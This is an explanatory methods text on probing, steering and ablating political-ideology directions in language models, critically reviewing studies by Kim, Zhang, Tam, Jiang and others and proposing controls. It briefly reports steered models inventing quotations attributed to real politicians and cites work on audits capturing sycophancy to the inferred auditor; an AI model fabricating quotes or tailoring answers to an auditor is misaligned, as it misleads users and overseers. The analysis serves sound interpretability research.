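The most useful related concepts to test are those that could plausibly produce the probe's results. Sentiment is one, given the scores for posts about Biden. To test for it, a researcher can rewrite each political statement in a friendly and a hostile tone while keeping its position, and can also run the probe on film reviews. An ideology probe should score favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same film similarly.

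Formality can be confounded with ideology when the two sides' texts come from different sources, such as official statements from one party and campaign tweets from the other. The test is again to rewrite the texts, in both formal and casual language.

Fame needs a different check because it isn't obviously tied to the left or the right. A probe may separate famous politicians clearly by ideology but give obscure ones readings near the average, whatever their views. To test for this, one can correlate the number of news stories about each politician with how far their reading lies from the centre, then see whether the outside scale shows the same relationship. If obscure politicians have extreme voting records but moderate readings, the probe is partly measuring how much information the model has about them.

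Economic and social ideology are the hardest related concepts to separate, because American politicians who are conservative on one are usually conservative on the other. European parties combine the two in more varied ways. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey scores them on an economic left–right axis and on a cultural axis that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* maps parties and language models on these two axes.

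The same scores could show what the American probe measures when applied to foreign parties. If its readings correlated perfectly with the cultural scores in a country where the economic and cultural scores correlate at −0.4, the readings would also correlate with the economic scores at −0.4. This might explain some of the negative results that Kim and colleagues found, though the Manifesto Project's scale mixes economic and cultural issues.

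### Splitting left and right into finer concepts

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues divide left and right into four pairs of concepts, with the left-wing concept first: equality or market in economics, globe or nation in foreign affairs, liberty or authority in civil matters, and progress or tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write statements from each side about 970 AllSides headlines, roughly 10,000 statements in all. They used these statements to derive directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

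The table gives the range, across models, of the average accuracy in telling left-wing from right-wing statements. Each average covers the four pairs, using the best layer for each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted probe | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Difference of averages | 0.644 | 0.923 |
| Principal direction of paired differences | 0.503 | 0.843 |

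The main evidence that the concepts are separate comes from comparing their directions. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the principal directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing concept, had a similarity of 0.85. At layer 28 it was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the concepts are not distinct in the model's early layers and that their method separates them in later ones.

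The early similarity could come from vocabulary. GPT-4o's instructions included lists of keywords, and "regulation" appears in the lists for both economic equality and civil authority. The first list also includes "planned economy" and the second "centralization", so both sets of statements probably mention government control often. A direction that responded to such language would produce the similarity without any confusion between left and right.

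The later separation is also weak evidence for distinct political concepts, because each pair of concepts has its own topics. The economic statements are about jobs, taxes and banking, while the civil ones cover topics such as guns, abortion and voting rights. Directions that responded only to the partisan vocabulary of each topic would also differ. Noise can produce low similarity too, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Low similarity is therefore little evidence of distinct concepts in the models where the principal direction was barely more accurate than guessing.

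Hu and colleagues also compared their fitted probes with a probe trained on a single left–right axis. The single-axis probe did nearly as well on held-out statements but worse on statements from a political quiz called 8values and an AllSides bias-rating exercise. That is a real advantage for the finer probes, although the sources were not entirely new, because Hu and colleagues had taken their concepts and keywords from 8values and their headlines from AllSides.

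The researchers report high accuracy for each finer probe on all the new statements together, including those about other concepts. This is evidence against the probes cleanly separating the concepts. If a probe for economic equality can also sort statements about religion or immigration into left and right, it is responding to something the concepts share. Testing every probe on each set of statements separately would show how large that shared part is.

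To separate the concepts, the statements should cover the same topic and vary the economic and social positions independently. On childcare, for example, one statement could call for generous public payments so that mothers can stay at home, and another for private nurseries so that more mothers can work. The first is left-wing on economics and traditional on family life, and the second is the reverse. The set should also include the two more common combinations. An economic probe should group the statements by who pays, and a social probe by their view of the family.

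## Changing the direction and watching the output

A probe that agrees with several outside measures may still detect information that the model never uses when it generates text. Steering and ablation test this by changing the model's activations during generation.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The dose α sets the size of the push. On a scale where conservatives score higher, a positive dose should make the text more conservative and a negative dose more liberal. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If v has length 1,

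h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the toy example from the start, the minimum wage sentence had the activation (2, 3, 1), and the fitted weights (0.5, −0.5, 0) gave it a reading of −0.5. Adding twice the weights gives (3, 2, 1), which has a reading of 0.5, the same as the right-wing sentences. Ablating the direction instead gives (2.5, 2.5, 1), which has a reading of 0.

Zero is not always a neutral value. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how to switch the language a model writes in, subtracts the average activation μ before ablating:

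h′ = h − ((h − μ)·v)v

This gives every text the average reading instead of zero.

Steering tests whether adding the direction to a model's activations is enough to change its output, while ablation removes the direction to test whether the output depends on it. The results can differ because a model with several ways of producing the same opinion may respond to steering along one direction and still produce that opinion when the direction is removed.

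The direction that best separates two classes may steer a model poorly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the difference between the class averages gave the best separation at the chosen layer, but steering with it raised the success rate only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four fitted probes, one for each type of conflict between instructions, raised the success rate to 0.530.

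### Steering statements on nine issues

Kim and colleagues steered three models with the probes they had fitted to lawmakers' voting scores. They changed the K heads that best predicted those scores, at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is a head's activation, θ is its probe weights and σ is the standard deviation of its activations. Each prompt asked for a statement on one of nine issues, such as abortion or climate change, and started the answer with "I believe that". The models wrote 1,134 essays, one for each combination of three models, nine issues, six values of K from 16 to 96, and seven doses from −30 to 30.

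GPT-4o rated the political ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale. The correlation between dose and rated conservatism was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. These figures cover only the essays written with 64, 80 or 96 heads steered, which is the more favourable half of the experiment because steering worked better with more heads.

The correlations are still unlikely to be due to chance. Each is based on 189 essays. Even if the three values of K had produced identical essays, leaving only 63 distinct ones, the standard error would be about 0.13, a third of the smallest correlation. The probe weights also determined the expected sign beforehand, and the correlation had that sign in all three models.

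Kim and colleagues take the higher figure for Llama 2 as a sign that it is more sensitive to steering, but part of the difference between models could come from the size of their activations. If one model's activations were twice as large as another's, its σ would double and its fitted weights would roughly halve. At the same steering strength, the formula would then add a vector of about the same size to both models, which would be a smaller change relative to the larger activations.

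The sample essays change in both position and style. Without steering, Llama 2 supports same-sex marriage. At a steering strength of 20, its position changes but is confused, since the essay first says that people should be able to marry whoever they choose, then defines marriage as between a man and a woman.

Llama 2's essays on a nuclear energy law passed after its training data ended support the law at doses of both −20 and 20. The liberal version mentions marginalised communities, and the conservative one warns against relying on Russia and China for energy. Dose and rating correlated at 0.479 for this law and 0.470 for a car workers' strike that also happened after the training data ended. Each correlation comes from 21 essays, and with that sample size it needs to be about 0.43 to be significant. Steering therefore seems to work on events that are not in the training data, but the essays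 on the law show that the rating can change while the position stays the same.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Kim and colleagues asked ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) to rate 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.952 with the people's average. The agreement is close, but all 21 essays came from Llama 2, and both GPT-4o and the people could have been responding to style. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the writer's ideology, not which policy the text supports, and vocabulary is reasonable evidence of a writer's ideology.

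At steering strengths beyond ±30, fewer than 40% of each model's essays were coherent, and at −50 Mistral repeated the same phrase about not being able to work. The main experiment therefore stops at ±30, but steering may already have damaged some essays near that limit.

### Heads that predict ideology but do not steer

Kim and colleagues also steered the earlier and later layers of Llama 2 separately. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.540 for layers 1 to 21 and −0.022 for layers 22 to 32, so steering the later layers had essentially no effect on the rated slant.

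Many late heads still predict ideology well. The seventh-best head in Llama 2 is in layer 26 and reaches 0.840 on held-out lawmakers, 0.014 below the best. In Vicuna, five of the ten best heads are in layer 22 or later, including the top two. Because Vicuna is derived from Llama 2, its late heads may be equally ineffective for steering. That could help explain why Vicuna had the best probe and the weakest response to steering.

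The late intervention may have produced a null result because the model's output is already largely determined by those layers, although the heads there still carry information about politics. The intervention may also have been weaker. If the test split the 96 best heads by layer, it would have steered fewer heads in the late group, since most of the best ones are in the middle. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so the same push changes it proportionally less. Repeating the test with equal numbers of heads in each group, and with pushes scaled to the size of the residual stream, would show whether the null result holds.

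The null result for late attention heads does not rule out an effect on political output from other parts of the late layers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four models. The MLP neurons whose activations differed most between the copies were mostly in the top layers. Copying the right-leaning activations of the general political neurons, about 4% of the total, into the original Llama 3.1 8B moved its answers to the right across topics. The researchers did not copy the top layers' neurons separately, so those layers may not have caused the shift.

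### Judging bias, voting and rewriting

If the direction represents ideology in general, steering should affect more than the tone of an essay. Zhang (2025) tested this on three tasks, using the same steering formula.

In the first task, the model being tested judged whether statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 240 statements in the names of 40 lawmakers, on six subjects such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Zhang averaged the tested model's labels at each of seven steering strengths from −30 to 30, then correlated the averages with steering strength. A negative correlation means that steering the model left made it label more statements conservative.

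| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Steering 32 heads at −30 made Llama 2 call most statements conservative, and steering them at 30 made it call most of the same statements liberal. Zhang suggests that steering a model left moves its viewpoint left, which makes everything else look further right.

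Llama 3.1 mostly showed the opposite effect, and the sign of the correlation changed twice as the number of heads increased. Each larger set of heads includes the smaller ones. Adding 16 heads changed the correlation from 0.43 to −0.55, and adding another 32 changed it to 0.94. If all the heads carried the same ideological direction, adding more should strengthen the effect, not reverse it. Zhang proposes that Llama 3.1 merges ideology and the perception of bias into one dimension, but this does not explain why the sign depends on the number of heads.

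If a negative correlation shows that the model's viewpoint moved and a positive one shows that two concepts merged, any strong correlation supports the claim that the direction is ideological, and neither sign can count against it. Zhang had predicted the pattern seen in Llama 2, so the Llama 3.1 results should count as a failed prediction at four of the five head counts.

The published coding adds to the uncertainty because it scores liberal labels 2 and conservative labels −2, which would make the correlation for Llama 2 positive. Zhang presumably reversed the scores. Reversing them would not affect the contrast between the models if all the models were coded the same way.

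The correlations also look stronger than the evidence behind them. With seven data points, a correlation needs an absolute value of at least about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and five of the fifteen are not significant. Averaging removes the variation between statements, and a correlation does not measure the size of a change. If the average label rose from 0.01 to 0.07 in equal steps, the correlation would be 1, even though hardly any labels had changed.

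A random direction could also produce a correlation near 1 or −1. The model answers by completing "The statement is", and steering in almost any direction will make either "liberal" or "conservative" slightly more likely. If this effect grows steadily with steering strength, the seven averages fall close to a straight line. One could check for this by including statements with no political content, such as the time of a meeting. If the steered model calls those liberal too, steering has made the word "liberal" more likely without changing the model's political viewpoint.

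In the second task, the model had to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as a liberal or a conservative, using 40 wordings of the question. Zhang limited doses to ±20 because larger ones often made the answers incoherent. The bias task kept doses up to ±30, but its answers were short labels, in which damage is harder to notice.

When answering as a liberal, all three models nearly always chose Biden, regardless of how far they were steered left or right. When answering as a conservative, Llama 2 chose Biden more often as it was steered further right. Llama 3.1 chose him less often, as expected, and Qwen's choices hardly changed. In the later thesis, Zhang describes the shifts in Llama 3.1 and Qwen as weak and inconsistent.

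This failure is surprising for a direction fitted to American lawmakers, since few choices are more partisan than the one between Biden and Trump. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on other representations, that safety training may bias the model towards Biden, or that the instruction to answer as a liberal or conservative may outweigh the steering. Removing that instruction would test the last explanation. Measuring the probabilities of both names, instead of recording only the chosen one, would also reveal any shifts too small to change the vote.

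In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 classified the results. As in the essay experiment, the rewrites moved left when steered at −30 and right when steered at 30. In one example about transgender students, the original statement supports both privacy and safety. The left-steered rewrite keeps the concern for privacy and adds phrases about justice and systemic oppression, while the right-steered rewrite is incoherent. Much of the visible change is again in vocabulary.

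### Steering with the tweet direction

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B along the direction fitted to tweets while the model completed 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects. Tam intervened at layer 18, where the direction was already stable and 14 layers remained to process the change. Each change was 15% to 30% of the activation's length.

The pushes were probably very large compared with the differences between tweets. The parties' average readings were only 0.166 apart. If the direction has length 1, a push of length 0.166 would move the reading by that much. That is 15% of the length of an activation only 1.1 long, and activations with 4,096 numbers are usually much longer. Even the smallest push may therefore have moved the reading far outside the range of the tweets.

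Some completions changed position. The prompt "Medicare for All would" led to praise for universal coverage after a leftward push and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. The model also invented quotations from real people whose politics matched the direction of the push. It attributed the attack on Medicare for All, including a made-up estimate of the tax increase, to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

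In other examples, steering changed the speakers without changing the position to match. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal. The left-steered one quoted the Democrat Harry Reid, and the right-steered one cited medical associations. On packing the Supreme Court, the left-steered text had Barack Obama condemning the idea. The right-steered text called it a power grab by Trump, then argued that changing the number of justices was constitutional.

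Steering also changed the answers to some questions that were not explicitly political. When asked where to move, the left-steered model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle, while the right-steered model listed affordable cities such as Omaha and Tulsa. Answers about cars and home energy showed no clear partisan difference. This suggests that the direction does not make every answer partisan, but Tam shows only five such questions.

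Tam presents selected examples and does not give scores for all 150 prompts, so it is unclear how often steering worked. In the follow-up paper, Tam acknowledges that amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa. Blind ratings of all the completions would show whether these cases were rare.

### How style can change a position

A direction that carries only partisan style can still change which policy a text supports, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. Suppose steering makes "hardworking taxpayers" more likely in a sentence that begins "Medicare for All would". In the training data, sentences containing both phrases usually oppose the programme, so the model's sentence will probably oppose it too.

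For example, suppose a model opposes a policy in 80% of the texts it begins in conservative vocabulary and 20% of those it begins in liberal vocabulary. If it begins half its texts in each vocabulary, it opposes the policy in 50% of them. If steering raises the share of conservative openings to 90% and has no other direct effect, opposition rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. Raters would see a large change in position, though the steering direction contains no information about the policy.

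Invented speakers can work the same way. Once the model has written Mo Brooks's name, a hostile remark about Medicare for All follows naturally. This would also explain the completions about the Supreme Court, where steering may have selected a speaker or a tone but not a consistent position.

To test for this, a researcher can steer only the first ten words and let the model finish normally. If the rest is as partisan as under continuous steering, the first ten words are enough to produce the effect. The researcher can also give the steered model a fixed, neutral opening and compare the probabilities of "support" and "oppose" as the next word. The model then cannot write partisan phrases first, though steering could still favour one of the two words for reasons other than ideology. Reversing the question, so that the same policy position requires the opposite word, would control for that.

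Even a direction with no political labels can change political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion directions and gave them the questionnaire that German voters use to compare their views with the parties' positions. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed stable in all 84 steered conditions.

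The audit concludes that steering affected concrete policy answers rather than partisan identity. This is a reason to measure the two separately. However, a party ranking may also be less sensitive, because a few answers can change without changing the order. The result comes from one model because the others hardly varied their answers. Qwen gave a fixed answer to 89% of the questionnaire's statements and Gemma to 95%.

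Given the audit, a shift in policy answers is not enough to show that a direction is political. If a direction learned from partisan tweets also carries anger or enthusiasm, those emotions could produce part of the shift. However, changing a direction does not necessarily affect every kind of answer. Hollbeck and colleagues also built a direction for two styles of moral reasoning, and in Mistral it changed answers to moral questions without affecting results on either political test.

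### What remains after ablation

When Tam removed the partisan direction, the completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain description of his office. Other completions kept a political lean. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care and physicians' autonomy, and it wrote that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam also counts the completion on the Supreme Court as left-leaning, but it describes court packing as a disaster for democracy, which is closer to the usual conservative position.

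Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction at layer 18, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. The choice of zero may also matter. In Tam's follow-up, 84 ordinary prompts had an average reading of 0.169, so setting the reading to zero would push a typical prompt left by about the distance between the parties' average tweets. That shift is probably much smaller than the steering doses, but setting the reading to the average instead would avoid it.

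If a model's political lean survives ablation, the model may still be relying on partisan information that remains in the activations. Jiang (2026) gives a simple example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose an activation contains the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Ablation leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe can read the fact from the second number, and so can the rest of the model. If the model had been using the first number, its performance would collapse even though the fact is still available.

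Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track patterns, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones. After ablation, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked (in one network, 0.987 before and 0.988 after). The size of the performance loss therefore could not show whether the network needed the information.

A stronger test removes one direction, fits a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions is damaging in itself, so the test compares the result with removing an equal number of random directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found by repeated probing reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing as many random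 directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

The same procedure can show that a network does not need the information. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance without changing the network's performance. But the procedure covers only information that a linear probe can read. In most of the larger, pretrained models, removing up to 256 directions, the limit Jiang set, did not bring the probe down to chance.

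Jiang did not study politics, but the simple check also applies to the tweet probe. After ablation, one would fit a new party probe at layer 18. If its AUC were still about 0.93, the ablation would not have removed the partisan information from that layer. If the AUC fell to 0.5 at layer 18 but rose again at layer 20, later layers would have rebuilt the signal from information that a linear probe could not read at layer 18.

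Repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction is harder to interpret for politics. Party is related to topic, region, vocabulary and tone, so removing everything that predicts party would also remove much of the information about them. If the model then wrote worse political essays, that would not show that it had relied on a representation of ideology. Matching the texts on topic and vocabulary before fitting each probe would make the test more specific to ideology.

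Jiang also found that the layer where a probe performs best differs from the layer where ablation does the most damage. In one language model trained to count nested brackets, the probe performed best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. This is another reason not to choose a layer for intervention by probe score alone.

### Controls for an intervention

The most basic control is to steer with random directions of the same size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, fitted a direction on 200 questions and steered with it on 617 others. Going from the lowest to the highest steering strength changed the result significantly for the fitted direction (9.1 percentage points), but not for a random direction (−0.8) or one perpendicular to the fitted direction (−0.3).

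A political study should use many random directions, because a single one might by chance make liberal or conservative words more likely. In the essay experiment, each head would get a random vector of the same length as the one it replaces. If none of 99 random sets produced as high a correlation between dose and slant as the probe weights did, the p-value would be 0.01. Probes fitted to shuffled voting scores would provide a stricter test, because their weights come from the same procedure and are more likely than random vectors to lie along directions in which the activations vary. Jiang similarly compares ablating the probe's direction with ablating random directions that carry about as much variation.

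Comparing the probe with random directions can rule out general damage to the model as the cause of its changed answers, but it cannot rule out style. Testing for style requires a direction that captures only vocabulary. This can be the difference between the average activations for conservative and liberal wordings of the same position, such as the earlier sentences about "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". If steering with this direction changes policy answers as much as steering with the political probe does, there is no reason to attribute the probe's effect to ideology. A direction for position, built the same way from opposing sentences in the same vocabulary, should change policy answers more and style less than the vocabulary direction does.

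In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built filters that keep several directions associated with political leaning and compared them with filters built from neutral sentences on the same topics. The political filters preserved more of the left–right contrast in every comparison, so shared topics cannot explain the whole contrast. However, the political sentences could still differ from the neutral ones in partisan wording, and the researchers caution that the extra directions may reflect topic or wording.

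The researcher should state the expected sign and the number of heads before running the test, then report results for every dose and head count. Plotting the change for each prompt is more informative than correlating a few averages because it shows whether the output shifted a little on most prompts or a lot on a few, and whether the effect comes only from the largest doses.

A study should check coherence at each steering strength, separately for left and right, because steering in one direction can damage the text more than steering in the other. Zhang's rewrites often lost fluency when steered right. If a rater gave garbled text a middle score, the conservative effect would then look weaker. Excluding garbled texts does not fully solve this, because the remaining prompts may be the easiest to steer. A study should therefore report results with and without the garbled texts.

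Researchers can check whether changing the direction affects more than politics by giving the steered model unrelated tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems, summarising a recipe and reviewing a film. Worse arithmetic would indicate that the change has damaged the model's general abilities, and harsher film reviews would suggest that the direction represents negative emotion.

Finally, the rating has to measure position separately from style. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) scores political bias by counting keywords from lists of social and economic terms. A direction that only makes those words more frequent would count as a success, even if the text supported the same policies as before. Raters should read each text without knowing how strongly the model was steered, ignore its keywords and quoted speakers, and say which policy it supports. This instruction may not be enough, so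 researchers can first test the raters on texts that argue a liberal position in conservative vocabulary. Raters who call those texts conservative cannot tell whether steering changed the argument or only the wording.

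## Comparing the probe with the model's own political answers

A direction can predict politicians' positions, and even change a model's text when researchers steer the model along it, but still not measure the model's own political position. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 84 prompts, and the readings along the direction averaged 0.169, on the Republican side of zero. The lowest was −0.011, yet the text was balanced. For example, the model continued "Abortion access in America should be" by calling the topic complex and sensitive, then gave arguments for and against.

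Kim and colleagues also got readings on the conservative side. They had each of their three models write 90 essays on nine contested topics, with no viewpoint specified, and averaged the readings of the 96 best heads over every token. The averages were 0.143 in Mistral, 0.054 in Llama 2 and 0.048 in Vicuna. But in their steering experiment, the essays written without steering had average ratings on the liberal side, below 4 on a seven-point scale.

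The paper describes that scale in two conflicting ways. GPT-4o's instructions define 1 as strongly conservative and 7 as strongly liberal, which would make a rating below 4 conservative, but an appendix and a diagram put the liberal end at 1. Only the second version fits the results, because the ratings rose as the researchers steered the model in the conservative direction, and the sample essays steered that way read as more conservative. Kim and colleagues presumably reversed GPT-4o's ratings before analysing them. The unsteered samples also support same-sex marriage and a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, so "liberal" seems the right description.

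However, the probe's readings and the raters' scores come from different essays. Some of the prompts for the 90 essays the probe read asked for an overview or summary of the debate, which invites both sides, while the rated essays began with "I believe that", which calls for an opinion. Finding out whether the probe and the raters really disagree would require scoring the same essays both ways.

### Why the zero point moves

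A probe's zero depends on the texts used to fit it. Suppose a new kind of text changes the average activation from m₁ to m₂ for reasons unrelated to politics, such as length or formatting. With probe weights θ, every reading then shifts by

θ · (m₂ − m₁)

If the probe's weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0) and chat replies raise the first number in the activation vector by 0.4, the probe scores every chat reply 0.2 further right. Fitting the probe doesn't prevent this, because the shift never occurs in the training texts.

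Correlations cannot reveal a misplaced zero either, because adding a constant to every reading leaves them unchanged. A probe could perfectly rank a set of lawmakers and a set of news outlets and still put zero in the wrong place for both.

Kim and colleagues fitted their probes at the end of a short prompt about a named lawmaker, then read them at every word of an essay, a very different kind of input. In Mistral, the token readings had a standard deviation of 0.649, nearly twice that of the other two models. The researchers interpret this as more diverse perspectives, but Mistral's probe could also be noisier on ordinary words. Testing it on essays about gardening would show how much its readings vary without a political perspective to detect.

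Tam tried to explain the offset of 0.169 with the sparse autoencoder from the tweet study. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding the active features to a fixed vector. The fixed vector contributes 0.114 to the average reading, the features 0.041 and the reconstruction error 0.013. Tam attributes the fixed vector's contribution to the position of congressional tweets on the axis.

That explanation does not work. The probe's average reading is −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets, so the average for all the tweets must lie between those values, whatever the mix of parties, and cannot be 0.114. The fixed vector is also the same for tweets and prompts, so it cannot account for any difference between them. The difference must come from the other two parts, which add up to about 0.054 for the prompts and between −0.200 and −0.034 for the average tweet.

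Tam's account of the features is more convincing. One feature supplies 79.4% of their net contribution and is the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts. The tweets that activate it most cover subjects from Afghanistan to civil rights, but they share a format of numbered points, cited statistics and formal investigative language. Republicans wrote 18 of these tweets and Democrats wrote 2. The probe could therefore score an assistant trained to give structured, informative replies as Republican because of their format. But the 79.4% figure overstates this feature's importance, because the net contribution is small. Features pushing right add a total of 0.232 on average, and those pushing left subtract 0.191. This feature adds 0.03, about a seventh of the total push to the right.

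Neutral texts in the new format can reset the zero. A researcher would run the probe on, say, 50 prompts that people from both parties consider neutral, written like the prompts of interest, and subtract their average. Clearly liberal and clearly conservative texts in the same format can then set the unit:

adjusted reading = (reading − neutral average) / (half the gap between the conservative and liberal averages)

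Suppose the neutral prompts average 0.17, the liberal ones 0.09 and the conservative ones 0.25. A reading of 0.15 looks Republican on the tweet scale, but it is 0.02 below the neutral average. Dividing by 0.08, the distance from the neutral average to the liberal one, gives an adjusted reading of −0.25, a quarter of the way from neutral to liberal. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.07, as in Tam's prompts, 50 neutral texts would give the neutral average a standard error of about 0.01.

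Choosing neutral texts to set the probe's zero is partly a political judgement. Recipes are uncontroversial, but they differ in topic from political prompts, which can also shift the probe's readings. A useful alternative is a mirrored pair of prompts. One could ask for the best argument for a higher minimum wage and the other for the best argument against it. The midpoint of the two readings would then be the zero for that topic.

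### Before and after alignment training

Tam also ran the 84 prompts through the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Its readings ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The aligned model's readings ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The base model often wrote as if it were whoever the prompt mentioned. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as the foundation, praising free enterprise and limited government. This prompt had the highest probe reading. The prompt with the lowest reading was about the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and the model completed it in the first person plural. The aligned model described both organisations from the outside.

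A few such prompts affect the comparison a lot. Tam's figures imply that the Heritage Foundation prompt alone produces about 29% of the variance in the base model's readings, and that the three prompts with the most extreme scores Tam mentions produce about 44%. Without those three, the base model's standard deviation would be roughly 0.18, still more than twice the aligned model's, so they don't explain all of the narrowing.

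The evidence that the narrowing is political is weaker. Tam fitted the direction to the aligned model's activations and warns that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. Fitting a second probe to the base model, using the same tweets, would give that model its own scale. A simpler check would be to run the tweets through the base model and measure the gap between the parties along the existing direction. In the aligned model the gap is 0.166. If it were 0.5 in the base model, alignment training would have shrunk everything along this direction, which would explain the narrower range on the 84 prompts.

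Chat formatting could also narrow the range of the aligned model's readings. If that model received each prompt inside the usual chat markers, its readings all came from the same closing marker, while the base model's came from the prompt's final word, which varied between prompts.

Tam argues that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. The five features with recognisable political content were sometimes active in the base model but never in the aligned one. Pushing the activations along two of them made the base model's text partisan but left the aligned model's text balanced. This is good evidence that the aligned model is less responsive, but "disconnected" is too strong, because pushing the aligned model along the full probe direction did produce partisan text in the earlier tweet study. The largest push along the feature for attacks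 on Joe Biden also moved the probe's reading by only 1.46, whereas a push of the same length along the full direction moved it by 12.

### Measuring the answers

The probe's readings can't be compared with the model's behaviour unless that behaviour is also measured. Tam read the completions and judged them balanced, but reports no independent ratings. Even a list of arguments for and against can favour one side through its order, length or wording.

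The most common measure is a forced-choice questionnaire. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Political Compass, in which respondents choose how much they agree or disagree with each of 62 statements. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Fixed answers are easy to score, which allowed the researchers to collect more than 260 million of them, but respondents can't give reasons or qualify their answers.

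A questionnaire's wording can also favour one side. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 Political Compass statements for which agreement is right-wing, 20 for which it is left-wing and 6 with no clear political content. A model that agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20)/62, or 0.26 to the right, even if it had no consistent political view.

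Simulated roll-call votes place models on the same ideological scale as politicians. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote as members of the House on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor since 2007. They analyzed these votes together with those of 1,327 real legislators, using a scaling method related to DW-NOMINATE. They also gave the models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters.

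Open-ended questions don't force a model to choose between fixed options, but someone or something has to rate the answers. In *POW* (2025), models write an essay on each Political Compass statement and an assessor rates it. The paper predicts that models will refuse less often than when asked directly. The rater can be a person or another model, but a model's ratings need to be checked against ratings by people from both parties. Raters also have to decide how to score an essay that presents both sides, since a middle score could mean balance, moderation or confusion.

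### How far the measures agree

The choice of test can reverse the order in which models rank from liberal to conservative. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on roll-call votes but among the most liberal on the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The comparison group also matters, since the models looked moderate compared with legislators but all fell on the Democratic side compared with ordinary voters.

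An overall score can also hide large differences between topics. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal lean was strongest on subjects such as healthcare and climate. Most models fell between the two groups on gun control, immigration and taxes.

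Aldahoul and colleagues report that models' answers under different wordings of the instruction had an average agreement of about 0.7 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. They call the models' positions essentially unaffected. That may be true of a model's overall position, but its individual answers are less stable. If a model supports half of the proposals, a κ of 0.7 means that about 15% of its answers change.

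Other small changes have similar effects. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models profiles of real adults in Chile, France and Brazil and asked the models to choose between pairs of policies. Reversing the order of the two policies changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices. Each profile could include the person's position on a numerical left–right scale. In one model, labelling the ends of this scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 20.5% to 28.1% of the choices. In Chile, the labels raised the correlation between the model's left–right divisions over policies and those of real people from −0.442 to 0.409, so without the labels the model largely reversed the divisions. But its agreement with individual people's choices rose by only 4.2 percentage points.

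Reversing the meaning of a question is another check, because a model may tend to answer yes whatever the question. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models left-wing or right-wing example answers, then asked them yes–no questions about economic and personal freedom. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways, so they combined both versions in their final experiment.

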